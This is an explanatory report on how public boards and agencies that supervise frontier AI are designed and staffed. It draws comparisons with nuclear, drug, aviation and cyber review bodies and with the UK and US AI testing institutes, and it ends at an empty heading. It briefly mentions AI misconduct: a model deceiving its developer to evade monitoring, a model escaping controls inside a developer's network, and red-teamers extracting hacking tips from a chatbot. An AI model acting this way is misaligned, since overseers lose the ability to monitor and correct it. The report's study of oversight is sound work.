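# Government boards and agencies that supervise frontier AI: how they are designed and whether they have the technical capacity

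## What a supervisory board for frontier AI would do

A supervisory body for frontier AI is a public office or board that oversees the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of its work is with documents. Companies send it their safety test results and incident reports, and it publishes advice on how they can meet their legal duties. Some governments have given this work to an ordinary agency. Others have proposed adding a board of appointed experts or letting approved private organizations do the checking. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union supervises the same companies under its AI Act of 2024.

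### Models, developers and safety tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so most laws use the amount of computation used in training, which a company can calculate beforehand. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, the research group Epoch AI placed three models above that threshold in May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The European threshold for the heaviest duties is ten times lower, and around fifteen more models fell between the two thresholds. Those counts are outside estimates, so even determining which models a law covers can take some technical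 skill.

The developer is the company that trains the model, as xAI trained Grok 4. California puts its heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A safety framework is a developer's own written plan for finding and limiting severe risks. Anthropic, for example, has set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. California's law requires a large developer's framework to address ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The developer chooses the content of the plan but must then follow it, so a supervisor largely checks whether the company is keeping its own commitments.

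Developers run safety tests, also called evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached one of these thresholds. A tester might ask the model for help with the steps of making a biological weapon and compare its answers with those of human experts. A test makes a model look safer than it is if the tester doesn't try hard enough to draw out what the model can do.

A safety incident is a legally defined event that caused severe harm or showed a raised risk of it, and that the developer must report. One example in the California law is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definitions differ on stolen weights. In California, the theft alone is not a reportable incident, because the law counts stolen weights only when death or bodily injury results. The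 European rules require developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the unauthorized copying of weights.

### Test results, incident reports and guidance

The fullest account of test results is the Model Report, which the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out for developers who choose to sign the code. In it, the developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It gives all the test results relevant to severe risk and explains how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores. It also attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples are probably the most useful part for a checker, because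 only the raw output shows whether a model with a low score tried the tasks and failed, refused them, or was scored wrongly by broken software. The developer gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it files an interim report first.

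Developers in California hand over much less. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the online portal through which developers submit these summaries in confidence. Readers can tell from a summary whether the developer did the assessment, but not much about how well it did it.

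Incident reports differ in the same way. California law requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The EU AI Office code lists nine items, including the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the developer's response, and a root cause analysis covering the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer can leave the root cause analysis for later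 reports, the last of which is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

The supervisory body itself writes the third kind of document, guidance, which is published advice on how to meet a duty. Guidance typically defines terms, gives examples and supplies a form to fill in. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) is typical, although it concerns "high-risk" AI systems, a separate legal category from frontier models. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission offers reporting template to AI providers for serious incidents*, the draft explains what counts as a serious incident, when to report it and whom to tell. Six weeks later the Commission published a separate template for the most capable models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents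 involving general-purpose AI models*.

Guidance is not binding in the way a regulation is, but companies have good reason to follow it. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers benefit from signing the European code because regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the AI Act, which saves them paperwork and legal doubt. The code itself is more cautious, stating that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Either way, whoever writes the guidance has a large influence on what developers do, and needs to know enough about the tests to write something sensible.

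### Agency, board and technical staff

A supervisory body can have up to three parts. The agency is a standing government office with employees, a budget and legal duties, such as California's Office of Emergency Services. The board is a group of appointed members who advise the agency, approve its rules or direct it. The technical staff can read a test report critically or run a test themselves, and they may work for the agency, a separate government institute or a contractor. California's present law provides for an agency but no board. The California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have created a Board of Frontier Models alongside an agency. The European AI Office has a scientific panel of independent experts to advise it.

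Boards differ most in what they may decide, and there are roughly four degrees of power, including advising and approving rules. For example, an agency may want to lower the training threshold so that its rules cover more models. If the board can only advise, the agency may go ahead even if the board objects. When the board has the power to approve rules, the new threshold takes effect only if the members vote for it.

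Both of those powers concern general policy. A board may also decide individual cases, such as whether a particular company's safety framework meets the law or whether a particular model may go on sale. The strongest power is to order a developer to hand over records, repeat a test or withdraw a model, with legal consequences if it does not. A board that can decide cases but not issue orders might find that a developer broke the law and have to rely on someone else to act on the finding. California already divides the work in a similar way. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. One board can hold several of these powers.

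### Boards on government's own use of AI

Many US states have an AI board, council or task force, but few of these supervise developers. In Texas, for example, the Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* set up a Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board "to assist state agencies" in developing and using AI. The board shares information between agencies, looks for places where AI could cut administrative work, and recommends removing rules that restrict innovation. It has eight unpaid members, six from state agencies and two from the public with expertise in technology. The law gives the board no power over companies that train AI models and doesn't require developers to send it safety reports.

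Governor Greg Abbott appointed the first members of Texas's AI advisory board in November 2025, for terms that run to September 2027 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board*, 2025). Four are chief information officers of state agencies (Government Technology, *Agency CIOs Compose Half of New Texas AI Advisory Board*). The two public members are executives at the IT services firm CGI and the data storage company Snowflake. This membership is sensible for a board that helps agencies buy and use software, but it would be odd for one that judges whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The names of such bodies are easy to misread, and StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* introduced the Texas body as an "oversight board".

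Alabama has a similar board to guide state government's adoption of AI and other new technology (Alabama Political Reporter, 2026). The Kansas Health Institute's (2026) table of state task forces and councils lists bodies in Alaska, Hawaii, Illinois and Guam, some of them only proposed, that can study and recommend but not make or enforce rules. Guam's task force comes closest to supervision because the legislature asked it to draft a framework for regulating AI in the private sector as well as in government. But it cannot enact the framework itself, and it dissolves two years after its first meeting unless the legislature extends it.

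### Technical capacity

A board with strong legal powers can still be unable to tell whether a developer's safety report is right. Technical capacity is the ability to check a developer's safety claims, and it has five components: skilled staff, access to models and records, computing power, money, and legal authority. Under the EU AI Office code, developers should give their own risk managers four of these: people, money, information and computation. An outside supervisor also needs legal authority because it can't rely on getting records just by asking, as internal staff can.

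Work by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, gives some idea of how much access and authority matter. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, which argued that the risks from its models were low, and METR staff reviewed different sections of it on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but redacted nothing. Anthropic gave METR access to extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,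 saying it could help other developers move faster.

METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to it. A public body with a legal right to the same records would not depend on the company's goodwill. But like METR, it might well be unable to show the public what it saw. California, for example, exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law.

A practical test of the five components is whether the body could find an error in a safety report that the developer had not pointed out. Such errors include a wrong number, a gap in the reasoning, and a conclusion stated more firmly than the evidence allows. A body that only receives, files and passes on reports does not pass this test.

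METR's reviews show what meeting the test looks like. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR objected that this argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. Finding a gap like that takes people who know the field and have time to read closely. METR also cited its own research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from surveys similar to Anthropic's. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterward.

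In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR, using figures from the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had acknowledged this uncertainty in the private version, where it wrote that exceeding a factor of two seemed plausible. METR caught that the public wording was firmer, which a supervisor with only the public report could not have seen.

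A supervisor would miss some errors even if it read all the company's documents. If a developer tested a model carelessly and so underestimated what it can do, the written record may still look consistent. To find such a mistake, the supervisor would probably have to test the model again, which requires access to the model, the computing power to run it, and staff at least as good as the developer's at drawing out its abilities.

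## Expert boards in nuclear power, medicines, aviation and cybersecurity

Regulators of reactors, medicines and aircraft have long had to check safety claims by companies that know the product better than the regulators do. Some use boards of outside experts, and researchers have studied a few of these boards in detail, down to individual votes. The best-documented examples are American, and the federal government cut back or emptied several of them in 2025.

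### The reactor committee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, employs its own engineers and consults a separate board, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. When a company applies to build a reactor, the NRC's engineers review the design and write a safety evaluation. The committee checks both the company's application and the engineers' evaluation, questions both parties, and writes to the NRC's commissioners with its own opinion. The commissioners make the decision and can disregard the advice.

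Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, the Act requires it to advise on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. Its report on a license application becomes part of the public record. Because the law requires this review, the NRC can't skip it to save time or avoid an unfavorable report. The committee also has its own support staff, including a technical branch that prepares members for discussions and handles contact with the NRC's engineers and the applicants. Members serve part-time, and without this staff they would depend heavily on the people whose work they review.

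In May 2025, President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* directed the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC interprets that minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The committee does other work only if the commissioners ask for it. Its earlier work had included safety studies and license renewals, according to Government Executive (2025). In the same article, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the committee had added members and expertise to deal with new reactor designs and would now have to shed them.

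The committee still meets. Its November 2025 agenda included the construction permit for the Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, according to PolicyRisk (2025), a service that summarizes federal notices. The same limits applied to its July 2026 meeting, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*. The president could shrink the committee by order, but only Congress can repeal its statutory duties.

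A legislature could give an AI board the same protection by making its review a required step and funding its staff. The committee's method would be harder to copy because it starts from a detailed evaluation by government engineers. California's Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries, so a board attached to it would have little to review except the developer's own account. Reactor designs also change fairly little during the years a review takes.

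### Advisory committees on medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In harder cases it can convene an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses the drug in public and usually votes. The vote does not bind the agency.

Most members of the FDA's advisory committees are doctors and scientists. The law also requires a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has added a patient representative. Permanent members generally serve for several years, and the agency brings in temporary members with relevant expertise for a particular meeting. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, counted the voting members at 88 meetings about drugs. The typical committee had 15 members, half of them temporary. The FDA therefore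 picks a large part of each panel after it knows which drug the panel will discuss.

Before a meeting, the FDA's reviewers and the company each send the committee members a briefing document. At the meeting, both sides present their case, members of the public can often comment, and the committee votes on questions the agency has written. A question may be as broad as "Does the evidence support approval?" or may ask whether the FDA should delay approval until a trial finishes. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, noted that the wording varied substantially, even between questions about the same kind of decision, and may have influenced the votes.

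The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined the 376 meetings from 2008 through 2015 at which a committee voted. The FDA departed from the recommendation 22% of the time, more often when the committee was divided. Daval and colleagues reviewed 409 meetings of the human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA followed 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could match to a later agency action. Chaudhry and colleagues found 85% agreement in a smaller set of meetings from 2017 to 2021.

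The two large studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA or its advisers are more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of the disagreements, whereas Daval and colleagues found that it more often approved a drug after a negative vote than turned one down after a positive vote. Much of the difference probably comes from how long each team tracked the FDA's decisions. Zhang's team counted only what the FDA did within a year, while Daval's followed each drug until November 2022. One year after a negative vote, the FDA had not approved 88% of the new drugs concerned, but by November 2022 that share had fallen to 67%. Among drugs the agency approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New evidence may have arrived in the meantime, but the FDA usually didn't reconvene the committee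 to look at it.

The pattern is similar for safety actions on drugs already on the market, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. Zhang found that the FDA departed from the committee's advice after 13 of 27 meetings on such actions, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. In 12 of those 13 cases, the agency had done less within a year than the committee wanted. Daval and colleagues set no one-year limit and found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26 such votes. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the FDA often acted late on safety advice. An AI board would face this problem whenever it recommended restricting a model that people were already using.

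An agreement rate of 88% is weak evidence that the committees influenced the FDA. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations: the advice may have persuaded the agency, the members may have predicted a decision it would have made anyway, or the agency may have arranged the committee to favor the result it wanted. The agreement rate also does not show whether the advice was right. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the votes with the drugs' later benefits and harms, and there is little later experience to compare for drugs the FDA never approved.

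The FDA has also used the committees less and less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which found only seven in 2025. Jefferies attributed the fall largely to a decision in September 2025 to phase out committee meetings on individual drug applications. The FDA went against the committee after three of the seven meetings, compared with a rate of 16% from 2020 to 2024, but seven meetings are too few to establish a trend in disagreement.

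An FDA official quoted in STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* defended the agency by saying that the committees are costly and slow, that members "do not do their homework", and that some may have conflicts of interest. But some of the trouble came from the government's own hiring freeze, which an agency insider told BioSpace, the first publisher of McKenzie's article, had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer drug meeting in May 2025. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of that meeting, had attacked the agency in 2022 for approving covid boosters for adolescents without consulting its vaccine committee, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

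The FDA began to hold "expert panels" instead. Daval and Kesselheim, in an article that RAPS summarized, argued that these panels looked like advisory committees but avoided the risk of an independent recommendation that the agency couldn't predict. They also noted that the law requires committee meetings on new drugs "regularly and at appropriate intervals". This duty is looser than the reactor committee's, which applies to each new reactor. In September 2026 the FDA changed course somewhat by announcing a nationwide effort to recruit new committee members (FDA, 2026).

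An AI board could easily adopt written questions and recorded votes, which show when an agency overrules its experts. Open meetings would be harder to adopt because, while a drug committee can discuss trial results in public, a board reviewing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would have to keep much of the evidence secret.

### Members' financial ties

Conflicts of interest are a problem for any expert board, because the people who understand a product best have often worked for the company that makes it. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), the largest study of this problem, covers 1,379 members of FDA drug committees and 15,739 individual votes at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

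Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high as for members with no ties. If a member without ties were equally likely to vote either way, the probability of a favorable vote would be about 60% for the first group and 83% for the second. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

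These are associations, and some of the effect may run the other way, since companies presumably invite people who already think well of their products. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that a simple count of ties is a poor guide, because "not all ties are alike". Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that a later paper argued conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes. Both findings can be true, because one member's bias rarely changes the majority in a committee of 15.

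Ties can also be indirect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes. Part of the problem is a badly designed form, on which members should declare such links under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the page space. The FDA issues waivers for this kind of tie at 27% of meetings and has never published them.

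*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a test the FDA has applied to members with direct financial interests. The agency could let a member take part if the interest was too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity and the agency's need for that person outweighed the conflict. An AI agency would have to grant many such waivers, because relatively few people can judge tests of a frontier model and a large share of them have worked for a handful of developers, often for pay that included stock.

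An agency might respond to Pham-Kanter's result on competing ties by appointing people with links to several developers. That could work when a board is judging one company's model, since its rivals gain from a strict decision. It would work much less well when the board is writing general rules, because all the developers may prefer weak ones.

A member can be biased without any money being involved. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the FDA's committees, treats "intellectual bias", a member's strong prior conviction, as a separate problem. Such bias can arise when a panel is chosen. In July 2026, for example, an FDA committee considered whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026) reported beforehand, in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts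 who promote the unproven chemicals*, that the panel would include people who promote the products. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reports that the committee then narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe or effective. Many AI experts have strong public views on catastrophe or overregulation, and whoever appoints a board can choose among them.

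### Boeing employees as the regulator's checkers

Aviation relies more on the manufacturer's own staff than on outside boards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes certain Boeing employees, called Authorized Representatives, to confirm on its behalf that a design meets its rules. This means the agency doesn't have to hire specialists in every system of every aircraft, but it creates a conflict of interest because the representatives still work for Boeing.

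Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In each crash, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The most detailed account of how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft is probably the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Its harsher judgments are those of one party, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing and FAA documents.

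The investigators documented four instances in which Authorized Representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Authorized Representatives knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, which later played a central part in both crashes, but the FAA did not hear of these concerns.

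Some of this was within the rules. Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result, for instance. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who responded as Authorized Representatives said they perceived "undue pressure".

The FAA was badly placed to discover these problems itself. Its offices did not share information well, and it did not press Boeing hard enough on pilot training and technical design. The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual did not know that Boeing had just redesigned the system to give it more control over the aircraft at low speed. In other cases, FAA specialists found faults but their managers overruled them in Boeing's favor, as happened with lightning protection on the 787. Skilled staff are of limited use if managers can set their findings aside without explanation. In a draft FAA survey, 43% of responding employees thought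 the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns.

Safety teams at AI companies are in a similar position to the Authorized Representatives. They design the tests, run them and write up the results, while their employer is usually in a hurry to release the model. The 737 MAX case suggests that the law should name the kinds of results that must reach the supervisor, especially any that contradict an assumption in the safety case, and should protect the employees who send them. Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer but for someone else, avoid part of this conflict of interest, and the private verifiers that California has considered might too. The comparison is weaker on standards, because the FAA had detailed written requirements that a better-informed engineer could have used to judge MCAS, and AI supervisors have few.

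### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Some boards investigate incidents after they happen. President Biden ordered the creation of one, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2021, and it began work within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in February 2022. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). Its members were government officials and private security experts. Its subjects included the Log4Shell software flaw, the Lapsus$ hacking group and the 2023 break-in to Microsoft Exchange email accounts (Gizmodo, *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*).

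The board had no subpoena power and relied on companies to talk to it voluntarily, but it still obtained admissions from Microsoft. Its April 2024 report concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the 2023 intrusion, in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial signing key. In November 2023 it admitted to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

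The board's industry members understood cloud computing in detail, but including them also gave competitors a role in judging one another. The board's first deputy chair, for example, was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud services.

In January 2025 the acting head of DHS ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in a memo that did not mention the Cyber Safety Review Board by name, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that all 15 board members lost their seats. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* argues that the dismissals derailed the board's early-stage investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into major telecom companies. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's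 cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to settle how it ran investigations. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected that any successors would have to restart the Salt Typhoon review more or less from scratch.

In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former DHS adviser predicted that replacing everyone at once would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to hear. Senators including Mark Warner later asked DHS to bring the board back. An AI board that exists only by executive order could end just as quickly, whereas the statutory reactor committee lost functions but kept its central task.

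AI developers have incidents that would suit this kind of investigation, and a board could spread the lessons to companies that had not yet made the same mistake. But it could rely less on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Microsoft could hardly deny the intrusion or refuse to discuss it, because the hackers had broken into government departments that were its customers. If a model evades its controls inside a developer's own network, outsiders may not know there is anything to investigate. An AI investigation board would therefore need mandatory incident reports, and probably the power to demand records.

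### A medicines-style regulator for AI

Some researchers and executives want to go further than advice and require government approval before a company can release a frontier model. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a scheme in detail, based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a computing threshold, and would have to give the regulator details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities would develop, and proof of its security measures. During training, the developer and regulator would write a list of requirements and plan an experiment for each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results, and only under stated conditions.

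Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple version of the medicines model would fit. They saw four difficulties:

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed compound at a stated dose, while a developer or customer can change a model's behavior after release through further training or new tools.
- The harms are deeply uncertain. Drug trials measure known outcomes in a known population, and nobody can yet list the ways a frontier model might cause a catastrophe or give them reliable probabilities.
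- The risks can spread. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a model could help one user harm many people who never touched it.
- Many parties share responsibility, including the developer, companies that build products on the model, and users.

Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether. They thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

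*Certified Safe* appeared at about the same time and answers several of these doubts. It relies on supervision from before training until after release, including the power to order a recall, which partly addresses the problem of a product that keeps changing. It also argues that the regulator's workload would be manageable because a computing threshold would exclude all but the most capable models. Epoch AI counted few models above California's threshold, which supports that argument, but *Certified Safe* warns that more efficient algorithms could either overwhelm the regulator with applications or make the threshold a poor guide to danger.

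Its reply on uncertainty is much less complete. It calls demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling difficulty, because a regulator would need both a comprehensive list of requirements and experiments that show a model meets them. I would also give less weight to its main evidence that the aviation model works.

The paper notes that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia aboard a model of aircraft the FAA had certified.

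Speed is a further obstacle. FDA reviewers take 6 to 10 months to decide on a drug application, after clinical trials that may have involved thousands of patients. A frontier model could be out of date before a review that long ended, but a shorter review would leave less time to find mistakes in the developer's tests.

The FDA also gained its present powers gradually. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze, having tested it only for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress passed a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA just 60 days to object. Congress did not extend the period to 180 days and require clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety until 1962. An AI regulator set up now would probably resemble the FDA of 1938, able to demand evidence and delay a release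 but lacking settled methods for judging whether the evidence was good enough.

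## Government testing institutes and the cost of technical capacity, 2023 to 2026

Specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can run their own demanding tests on frontier models, but no law lets them make a company hand a model over. The FDA had roughly the opposite problem in 1938, when it could demand evidence from drug companies but had few settled methods for judging it. According to a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), AISI has the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world. Its record is therefore a good guide to what a public body must spend to check a developer's safety tests.

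### The UK institute's staff and money

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of progress surprised even them. He announced the AI Safety Institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

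In May 2024 AISI's technical team had more than 30 researchers. It has since grown to more than 100, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026), and the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The staff, who do the testing, come from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The institute's advisory board includes the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

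AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing power in Britain's national research and supercomputing programs, so it doesn't have to buy its own machines.

Technical salaries are probably a fairly small part of that budget. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, according to The New York Times. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their pay would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget. The rest presumably goes on things like policy and security staff, computing and grants to outside researchers.

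### Access by agreement

AISI gets models through voluntary agreements with the major frontier developers, which often let it test a model before release. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

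It is less clear how much the companies share besides the models. AISI describes "privileged access to their development approaches", whereas The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. Both could be true, since a company can explain its general approach without handing over its data or code. With only the model, AISI can test how it behaves but would struggle to tell whether the company had trained it on questions like those in the test.

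Companies have reason to cooperate with AISI because its experts can find weaknesses in their models before criminals do. AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards, reports its findings to the developer, which then tries to fix the problem. In 2026 the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

Those reasons may not last. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that its way of working has been under threat. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risk, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. Others concern mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a developer.

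A legal power to demand models might also have a drawback. Developers can be fairly open with AISI partly because it cannot punish them, and they might share less with an institute that could fine them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says that as calls for regulation grow, the institute is in a delicate position. One solution would be to guarantee the testers access by law but leave penalties to a separate office, much as California has one office receive reports and another sue.

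### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in the same month that Britain launched its own, and it took its present name in June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary, as in Britain. Bills that members of Congress put forward in late 2026 would give the center new powers.

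The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the center would receive about $10 million that year. AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used, or nearly nine times as much. Ten million dollars would pay about 50 people at AISI's salary ceiling, with nothing left for computers, security or outside help.

That figure may leave out help from other federal agencies. Even so, a center with that budget would have to pick a few kinds of risk to test for and rely on what developers or contractors report about the rest. Such a small budget is odd given that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the United States. The newspaper also reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, with some similarities to the British approach. Such rules would give the center far more to do.

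### The December 2026 cyber test

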